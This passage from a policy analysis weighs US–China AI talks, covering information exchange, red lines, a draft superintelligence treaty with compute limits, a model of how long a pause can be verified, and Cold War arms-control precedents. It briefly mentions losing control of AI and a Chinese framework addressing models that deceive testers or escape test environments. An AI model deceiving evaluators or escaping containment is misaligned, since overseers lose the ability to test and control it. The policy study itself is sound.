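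The example shows that a safety standard can spread without a bargain. But public outrage did much to spread this one, and a quiet exchange between officials would not produce outrage. China also gave up little by banning edited babies, whereas a government that holds back a powerful AI model may think it is giving up the lead. The *c* in the earlier calculation was therefore probably low for the ban, but it is high for the hardest decisions about frontier AI.

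Sheehan makes the more practical reply that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, so the realistic alternative to a modest exchange is no exchange at all. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and worries that unrealistic goals would make the talks fail at the start. He concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then need to adapt quickly.

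This is a good argument for starting small, but it is less convincing as a plan for the years that follow, because building confidence takes time and AI is advancing quickly. Sheehan does not say how the two governments would know that exchanging information was no longer enough. MacCarthy and Schonander would delay red lines until there is a minimum of trust, but a serious accident could make limits urgent before then.

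## The case for talks that lead to agreed limits

Some advocates of US–China talks think limits on AI can't wait until the two governments trust each other. They see the race between the countries as the main danger, and exchanging information would not stop it. They want the talks to produce limits that bind both sides, which would move the talks from risk management to arms control.

### Why the race itself would be the danger

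Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race to superintelligence could go wrong in three ways. Either country could lose the race, the race could set off a war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they had built.

The danger of war comes largely from uncertainty. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each government could overrate its own strength. If a rival's systems seemed to be improving themselves quickly, a government might attack before it fell too far behind to catch up. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would do this, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

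Racing makes a loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. It also encourages secrecy and favours whoever takes the fewest precautions.

Better information might not help with any of this, because officials could know the risk and still accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect that officials in a race could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

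In the earlier calculation, the cost *c* of holding back is high mainly because the rival would gain ground. A mutual limit could lower *c* because the rival would hold back too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this choice in a preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and find that a joint pause can serve each country's own interest if the feared harm from losing control is great enough.

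The argument is weaker if only one country is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. They fear that American talk of a race could push Beijing into one. They support limits, but question whether states would accept the monitoring involved, and think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other efforts fail.

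### From red lines to a halt

In one of the more modest proposals, Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, calls for the two governments to agree on red lines and a mechanism for handling crises. A red line forbids a particular act and allows the rest of AI development to continue, so each side would give up less than under a general halt. The incident channel of September 2026 could become part of the crisis mechanism. The red lines would be new, and each side would need a way to tell whether the other had crossed one.

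Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants an AI version of the agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He supported the American chip controls in 2023. Later, on an eight-day book tour of China, he had about 30 conversations about AI and was surprised that people raised safety unprompted. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he told The Wire China that deterrence, perhaps with some limits on arms, might manage the rivalry between the two countries, but that keeping powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists would take a non-proliferation agreement.

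Under this agreement, each government would review AI models before release, much as the American drug regulator reviews medicines. Developers would also stop publishing the *weights* of powerful models, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. Mallaby thinks other countries would have to follow, because none has an independent supply of the technology. He would consider loosening the chip controls, which he thinks have left China only about six months behind, but only in exchange for a deal.

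This is a real bargain, and it includes the two subjects that MacCarthy and Schonander most want to keep out of the talks, export controls and open models. Beijing would have to change more than Washington, because most leading Chinese models are open. Mallaby admits that his evidence that Beijing might agree is thin. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

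Mallaby answers those who call China untrustworthy by asking whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who put missiles in Cuba, was reliable. Khrushchev is an imperfect example because he had been out of power for four years when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. But his government agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban crisis, so the general point holds.

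The most demanding proposal would stop progress towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

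The main limits depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, counted in individual arithmetic operations.

| Operations in a training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is below what developers already use. Under it, nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

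The draft would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the upper limit would match R1 after about 15 months. Inspectors would therefore interview the relevant researchers, who probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands.

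An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and each country would have a veto over the technical staff. On its own, this rule would let either country block a surprise inspection of its sites, although both would keep their intelligence services as a check.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, lose some benefits of AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The plan could last for decades. They also say the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These first steps would closely resemble the information exchange that others want for its own sake.

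### How long a limit can be checked

A pause is safe for a country only if it can discover a rival's cheating and respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), models how much time a country would have to do this. The paper tests Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

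The model begins with a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both pause, and then the follower secretly starts again. It makes progress through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If its own research moves at a steady speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and borrowed ideas close a share *d* of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches up in

*T* = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d* months.

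Borrowing becomes less useful as the gap closes, because there is less left to borrow, so catching up takes longer than the length of the lead. In Gan's main example, where the follower's own research also speeds up, closing the six-month lead takes 12 months.

Those 12 months shrink during the pause because both countries keep installing chips even though they have stopped improving their models. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. After a year of honest pausing it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though its visible gap with the leader has not changed.

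How much monitoring would deter cheating depends on the value of each outcome. Gan uses these values: 3.2 for a country that breaks out without an answer from its rival, 2.5 for each country if both keep the pause, and 1.0 for each if both race. If the rival finds out in time, both race and the cheater gets 1.0. If the chance of this is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the pause, when *p* is about 32 percent. Monitoring therefore has to give at least a 32 percent chance of exposing a cheater before it catches up. When the follower has less time to wait, inspectors must detect cheating faster to keep the same odds.

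Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, that amount covers enough monitoring only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
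|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

How long the pause can last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin. If the leading country needs two months to restart its own programme, the pause can last only until month 10.9. An agreement can also last longer if it commits both countries to the same safety research, because a safer pause is worth more to them. In Gan's example, this adds about six and a half months.

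Gan chose the values to illustrate the problem and says that no evidence guides some of them, so none of these dates is a forecast. The model also assumes that passing the paused leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that passes the leader during the pause would still lose the longer race to build the most advanced AI.

The general result is more convincing than the dates. As long as chips accumulate while models stay the same, a cheater needs less and less time to train a more advanced one. A treaty could slow this by limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use. Inspectors inside data centres would also help, because a cheater would have to either rely on hidden chips or expel the inspectors, which the other side would notice at once.

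Deterrence in this model also protects less than the word suggests. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, enough monitoring to cut that to 10 percent would cost more than three times what the pause is worth to either country, even at the start of the pause. A treaty that relies this much on the rival's good sense may not be enough for people who fear extinction.

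The model also shows a problem with Mallaby's bargain. If Washington gave up its chip controls to win an agreement, that agreement could be harder to check. A follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. At Gan's main estimate of monitoring costs, no pause between two such countries could begin. At half that cost a pause becomes possible again, so cheaper monitoring could make up for the loss of chip controls.

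### From Pugwash to the ABM Treaty

Supporters of limits often look to the American and Soviet agreement on missile defence as a precedent. In the 1960s both countries were developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming warheads. Many American scientists came to believe these defences would make both countries less safe. A government that feared its missiles would no longer get through would build more, and the defender would then want more interceptors.

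American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence, but their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced.

In June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged Kosygin to accept limits on missile defences. Kosygin refused because he thought it moral for a country to defend its people and wanted to deal with offensive weapons instead.

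A year later Moscow agreed to discuss both. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A separate interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side checked on the other mainly with satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

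In an influential 1992 account of this change, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that a community of American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control and persuaded their government to adopt it. Their ideas then spread to the Soviet Union through Pugwash and other contacts, and later through the negotiations. If he is right, talking changed how Soviet leaders understood their security, and unofficial meetings like those between Brookings and Tsinghua could do the same for AI.

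The rival explanation is that the military balance changed. In 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and the Soviet Union had far fewer, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. By about 1969 it had caught up, and limits would now preserve that equality. Missile defence was also expensive and easy to overwhelm with extra warheads. After the US Senate narrowly approved a new missile defence system in August 1969, Moscow also faced competition in a technology where the United States was probably stronger.

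The timing supports this explanation, because Moscow could have changed its position sooner if ideas had been enough. Soviet scientists had heard the American argument at least three years before Kosygin rejected it, and Moscow agreed to talks as its missile force was catching up.

But parity doesn't explain why the two countries limited defences so much more tightly than offensive missiles. The Soviet Union could have asked for large defences on both sides, which would also have been equal and would have fit Kosygin's moral view. Cost alone doesn't explain it, since Moscow kept spending heavily on offensive missiles in the 1970s. Soviet leaders probably had to accept at least part of the argument that defences would intensify the arms race to choose these limits.

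They may not have learned it from Americans. In July 1967, weeks after Glassboro, the Soviet weapons physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the leadership in favour of the American proposal on missile defence. His secret work kept him away from meetings like Pugwash, but he could follow the American debate. His case is closer to Elmgren's suggestion that people who read the same technical papers can reach the same conclusions separately.

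Most likely, parity made Moscow willing to accept limits, and shared ideas helped decide which ones. If so, talks on AI could prepare the terms of an agreement long before Washington or Beijing wanted one, but they probably couldn't make either government want it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and its future is uncertain. Experts still disagree about how dangerous it is.

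These differences make it hard to say what a treaty would forbid. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, put this objection to Mallaby. Inspectors can tell a civilian reactor from a weapon, but the same AI model can have harmless and harmful uses. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing limits on computation instead of uses. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

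Focusing on advanced chips makes AI look more like a nuclear material, since the chips are expensive, specialized and made in few places. Even so, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was much easier to check, because missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph. Satellites can also find data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing.

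SALT also shows how rivals can keep competing in areas an agreement doesn't limit. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries then added many more warheads. A cap on computation would similarly leave countries free to improve their training methods, which is why the 2025 draft restricts research. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements will let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, even if a treaty limits chips.

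The political conditions differ as well. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They see no such shared understanding on AI yet.

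China today is more like the Soviet Union of 1967 than the Soviet Union of 1972, because a freeze would keep it behind. Beijing might therefore be more willing to accept limits once it has caught up. But in Gan's model, a pause is hardest to verify when the two countries are nearly equal. If they are level when they pause, a cheater takes the lead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Soviet parity did not create a similar problem, because satellites could count missile sites just as well when the numbers were equal.

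Hatz still defends the comparison because failures and differences can also teach something. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning against asking a rival to accept permanent second place.

### The risk of asking too early

Those who want to exchange information without negotiating reply that asking for limits could end the talks before they achieve anything. Each government could see the request as an attempt to hold it back. Trump described Chinese caution this way in September 2026, and Chinese officials describe the chip controls in much the same way. An American proposal to freeze AI at its present level would probably strengthen their suspicion.

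The nuclear record partly supports this reply. The Baruch Plan would have covered the whole field of atomic energy, and after it failed, the two powers reached no major nuclear arms agreement for well over a decade, although the wider Cold War had much to do with that. At Glassboro, Johnson asked for limits on one kind of weapon. Kosygin refused, but his refusal did less damage, and Moscow agreed to talks within about a year. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a narrow request is safer than a sweeping one.

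The AI talks are also more fragile than the contacts of 1967. By early December 2026 they had produced only one publicly confirmed official round under the new arrangement, and the officials who run them also have to protect a trade truce. If a demand for limits caused a walkout, the two governments could lose the incident channel before it opened.

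## The case against the talks, and for pressure before talks

Some American critics see risks in the talks even if nobody asks for limits. They expect Beijing to use the talks to catch up in AI, or fear Washington will gradually make promises that only it keeps. Few oppose all contact. Most would accept a narrow channel, and some would tighten export controls at the same time.

### Who the sceptics are

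After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the American news site Semafor reported the views of three senators on AI talks with China. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was the most doubtful. He saw no path to useful talks "right now", was unsure that China was a trustworthy partner, and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's plan and hoped for "some kind of international agreement".

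Semafor observed that the debate does not split cleanly by party. Three senators are a small sample, but other positions fit the same pattern. MeriTalk reported that Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, wanted the two countries to share technical information and safety standards and perhaps agree on red lines. An article on the conservative website Townhall (2026) also favoured guardrails on a narrow set of risks. Pressure on China has support in both parties too. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a bipartisan consensus for tighter controls that re-emerged in November, after the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned in a scandal.

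Even Blumenthal conceded that there was "always the possibility" of a useful channel. Semafor mentions people who think a dialogue could backfire, but few, if any, of the named critics oppose all contact. They mostly disagree with supporters about how far the talks should go and what Washington should do in the meantime.

### Widening the lead first

Chris McGuire has made the most developed case for pressure. He led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, and in Trump's first term he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the May summit, calls for a narrow dialogue on safety combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

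He agrees with supporters of the talks that a terrorist with an AI-designed bioweapon would threaten both countries, and that they will eventually have to cooperate against such dangers. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling behind the United States. He put China about eight months behind in AI, close enough to hope to catch up. He expects that as long as Beijing has that hope, it will refuse any limit that would keep it behind and will use talks to ask for American technology.

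His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where he says Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) describes the meeting similarly but concludes, more mildly, that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI". That conclusion seems closer to the record, since Beijing did not send only diplomats. Beijing's open protest about the controls is evidence of different priorities but weak evidence of bad faith.

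McGuire also points to China's long reluctance to accept arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which he thinks made the hotline and test ban of 1963 possible after earlier nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing of substance.

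He therefore sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that a stronger China behaved well, or it could wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change minds. He rejects both as gambles. He wants Washington to close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy or smuggle American chips, rent them through the cloud, or make their own with American tools. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

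McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes American models four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. He argues that such a gap would give Beijing a strong interest in limiting American AI, and that it would accept limits on its own AI in return. He also expects Beijing would comply with the agreement, because it would expect the United States to detect cheating with its superior models.

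This plan depends on three uncertain outcomes. Tighter controls would have to widen the gap and keep it wide, Beijing would have to respond by bargaining instead of working harder to catch up, and Washington would have to offer real limits on its own AI once it was far ahead.

MacCarthy counters that Beijing already wants to avoid depending on American chips, and that the controls only speed up its move to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. McGuire in effect replies that self-sufficiency is far off, since he expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

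The Soviet precedent mostly weakens his argument about bargaining, since Moscow agreed to missile talks only as it caught up. Kimmel thinks China is doing the same today, building towards nuclear parity rather than negotiating while it is behind. The 1963 test ban is a partial exception, because Moscow signed it when its missile force was much smaller than the American one. But that treaty still allowed underground tests, so both countries could keep developing new warheads. A weaker country may accept a rule like that even if it would refuse one that kept it permanently behind.

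McGuire does not explain why Washington would accept limits from a position of great strength. The existing American lead made Trump reluctant to add guardrails in September, and a longer lead might make him more reluctant. McGuire also thinks no agreement can be verified under present conditions, so he is counting on better American AI to do the verification that inspectors can't.

A lead also protects Americans from only some dangers. If China were 24 months behind, its models would still reach today's American level in about two years. A terrorist could then use them, however far ahead the best American models were. The delay would give defenders valuable time to prepare, but McGuire's plan would leave the two countries without binding safeguards until Beijing changed its mind.

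Gan's model of a pause partly supports him, because a rival with fewer chips needs longer to catch up by cheating. Tighter controls could therefore make a later agreement easier to check, even if they did nothing to persuade Beijing to negotiate.

Other supporters of talks think Washington doesn't need to wait. The Townhall article argues that the earlier talks failed because the United States lacked leverage, and that it now has some. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who emphasize what Washington could learn about Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Some of that information would be useful even if the Chinese side never meant to sign anything.

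McGuire accepts part of this. In May he wrote that a dialogue could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations. According to VOA, he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel after the September summit that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He still thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, but he said dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

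Neither government accepted a limit in September, which fits McGuire's forecast. That result doesn't show whether his remedy would work, and supporters of the talks such as Kyle Chan had equally low hopes of a treaty. In May McGuire also expected nuclear weapons to be the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. That forecast would look too pessimistic if Beijing confirmed Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, in which the presidents agreed to keep people involved in all major military actions. Beijing had not confirmed it as of early December.

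### Drifting from dialogue into limits

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, worries more about what American negotiators might sign than about Chinese motives. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", warns that a productive dialogue can drift into binding limits. A country that honours them then loses ground to a rival that openly leaves the agreement, or stays in it and cheats.

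R Street thinks both are likely with AI. Counting a model's weights reveals little about what the model can do, and a research programme that broke a treaty would look the same as one that complied. R Street also distrusts the choice of Bessent to lead the talks, because finance officials might, without understanding the technology, produce commitments that look good at a summit.

R Street's example of a country openly leaving an agreement is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. R Street says Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, while the others had designed their navies around rules that Japan no longer recognized.

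The history is less one-sided. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934, but the treaty required two years' notice, so Japan remained bound until the end of 1936. Congress had already voted in March 1934 to build up to the treaty's limits, which the US Navy had not yet reached. The United States began building the North Carolina, its first new battleship since the treaty, in October 1937, about a week before Japan began the Yamato.

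The treaty system did limit the size of the American ship. The United States, Britain and France had agreed in 1936 to keep new battleships to 35,000 tons, and American designers stayed near that figure, while Japan's Yamato weighed about 64,000 tons. The 1922 treaty had also barred the United States from strengthening its bases in Guam and the Philippines, which Japan attacked in 1941.

But the treaty had allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States, and Japan could not match American shipyards in an open race. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent. Japan's departure was dangerous, but it also freed the United States, a much richer country, to build. An AI agreement with a long notice period might work similarly if the United States could restart its own programme quickly.

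R Street's argument is stronger on secret cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded a hidden weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections, and the scale of the programme was revealed only in 1989, by a defector. R Street goes too far in claiming that other countries never saw the cheating coming, since Washington publicly raised suspicions in 1980 after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, but the programme continued despite those suspicions.

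The United States gave up less under the treaty than R Street implies. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the signing, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. By the earlier calculation, renouncing them was a precaution worth taking whatever the rival did, but a promise to hold back frontier AI probably would not be.

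Both treaties were negotiations over limits from the start, so neither is a good example of drift. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing to scrap dozens of warships, and the negotiators of the biological treaty sought a ban from the beginning. This contradicts R Street's closing claim that both treaties started as talk, in the same way as the AI dialogue.

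Events in the autumn of 2026 are somewhat better evidence. Two months after the modest September agreement, Trump announced undefined "joint guardrails" and Bessent described an unwritten understanding on military AI. R Street had warned of roughly this, although none of it yet restricts what an American company may build.

The drift would harm the United States only if officials turned loose promises into real limits, Americans obeyed them while China cheated, and Washington noticed too late to recover. A treaty is unlikely to pass unnoticed, since two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. A president can make an informal promise alone, but he or his successor can also drop it. The more likely danger is a vague promise that only American officials take seriously.

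R Street supports continuous dialogue, a crisis channel, voluntary norms and an effort to build consensus on military AI. It is even more permissive on norms than MacCarthy and Schonander, who support the talks.

### Whether Chinese concern is for show

Another objection is that Chinese officials talk about AI safety mainly to look responsible. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China now at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has come close to arguing this. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) allows that Chinese engagement may have been "more performative than substantive".

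That remark is about Chinese diplomacy in the United Nations and the developing world, not the talks with Washington. Wong and Fedasiuk also conclude that the United States should take part in such forums, because Beijing gains influence there whether or not it is sincere. Fedasiuk is another sceptic who accepts a channel between the two governments. Shapero and Nazzaro (2026), in *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up*, quote his advice on the bilateral talks as "coordination, not cooperation".

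A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes harsher critics, who say that Beijing has long hidden its intentions in military contacts and arms control, and that it will use the AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. The contributor concedes that the critics may be right, but cites the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as proof that some progress is possible.

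The strongest evidence for the charge is the difference between what Beijing enforces and what it only recommends. Wong and Fedasiuk explain that one Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from any source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. That includes material the Communist Party finds politically inconvenient. The newest Chinese safety framework covers models that deceive their testers, escape from test environments or improve themselves, but it is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

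Chinese companies' safety reporting has also been patchy. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

By the same standard, American concern would also look insincere. The ChinaFile contributor notes that Washington's new oversight of models before release is voluntary. Both governments have been slow to impose rules on the most advanced AI, and the race gives both a reason to delay.

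There are also signs of real concern inside China. Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, reviews more than 60 articles and other items from mainland media about four Western essays on advanced AI. Their summaries were generally urgent and credible, although many avoided topics such as Party control. This coverage was for Chinese readers, so it was probably not meant to impress foreigners. But journalists and scientists do not make the decisions, so the papers and media coverage are only indirect evidence of what leaders would do.

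Sceptics could also cite Beijing's reaction in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by criticizing "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to keep its chip controls, which Beijing would have rejected anyway. Trump attacked efforts to slow AI on the same day, calling them a "SICK conspiracy".

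The charge of insincerity would hold if Chinese leaders were unwilling to give up anything to reduce these dangers. Their treatment of open models may be a useful test. Fedasiuk (2026) expects in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models will probably not remain freely downloadable. If they were closed, Chinese companies would lose users and influence abroad, so closing them would be stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech. But Beijing might also do it for commercial or military reasons.

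Sincere concern would not guarantee openness either. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, believes that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* also suggests that a major security incident could lead Beijing to restrict its open models. Judging by its conduct over COVID-19, however, Beijing would not disclose what had happened, which would be almost as bad as indifference for American officials relying on the incident channel.

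### Status, time and bargaining chips

The remaining objections are about what Beijing could gain just by taking part, such as status. Xi used the May summit to present China as America's equal, according to The Cipher Brief, and a dialogue between what Bessent called the "two AI superpowers" suits that purpose. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement. This may mean that Beijing valued the announcement more than Washington did.

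Status would matter if it changed what other countries did, such as by persuading them to adopt Chinese AI standards. Wong and Fedasiuk worry about that outcome, but they attribute it mainly to cheap Chinese technology, work in standards bodies and American absence. Trump had also given Xi a state visit, so a meeting of officials on AI probably added little to China's status. Kelly, who took part in unofficial contacts for the Institute for Security and Technology, replies in *Ahead of Beijing* that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession". That is true of the subject of the talks, but it doesn't address the worry that their ceremony confers status. Quiet meetings of technical staff would address that worry better.

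China might also use talks to buy time. Washington could delay a new restriction to avoid disrupting the talks, and Chinese companies would use the delay to catch up. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how China might use a similar tactic over Taiwan. Both governments endorsed "strategic stability" in May, and Beijing could accuse Washington of breaking that consensus by selling arms to the island. Harding does not apply the argument to AI, but Beijing could make the same accusation about a new chip rule.

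So far, the talks have not stopped Washington from acting, as its 2026 restrictions on Mythos and on chips show. It might have done more without them, but nobody outside the administration can easily check that. Delay favours China only if China is catching up, and it helps the United States if the American lead is growing, as Trump believes.

Finally, Beijing could demand concessions from Washington to continue the talks. The Carnegie Endowment article supports dialogue but calls scepticism about it "appropriate" and rejects any deal that trades looser chip controls for Chinese safety promises. Such a deal would give China hardware it could use at once, in return for promises that Americans might be unable to check.

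Beijing can demand concessions in return for talks only if Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does. If the talks covered only testing, an American negotiator could leave. Bessent has less freedom to do so because he also has a trade truce to extend.

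## What Beijing wants from the talks and what it suspects

Many people in Beijing fear that Washington will use the AI talks to keep China behind, while American sceptics fear that Beijing will use them to catch up. China's aims are harder to establish. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, admits that the Chinese government has not published a clear agenda for the talks, which has left Americans to shape many of the proposed topics. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that holds the unofficial talks with Brookings. Scholars like her can suggest what Beijing might accept, but they don't speak for the government.

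### The official line

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) is one of China's fullest public statements on AI. Xi gave the speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He asked how people could get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. By Xiao's count, one of the speech's four main parts was about safety. Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and he said AI should always be under human control.

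In the same speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Washington defends its chip controls on national security grounds, so they are fairly clearly the target. Beijing wants governments to keep AI under control, but not to use safety as a reason to deny the technology to others.

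China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. As host of the Shanghai conference, it backed two UN bodies, a global dialogue on AI and an international scientific panel (Xinhua, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明*, 2026). The UN suits China partly because developing countries, many of which want cheap access to AI, have a majority there. Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA), so the two governments are unlikely to agree on this.

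Chinese officials don't treat the UN as a substitute for talking to Washington. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue the bilateral dialogue and repeated in the same answer that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

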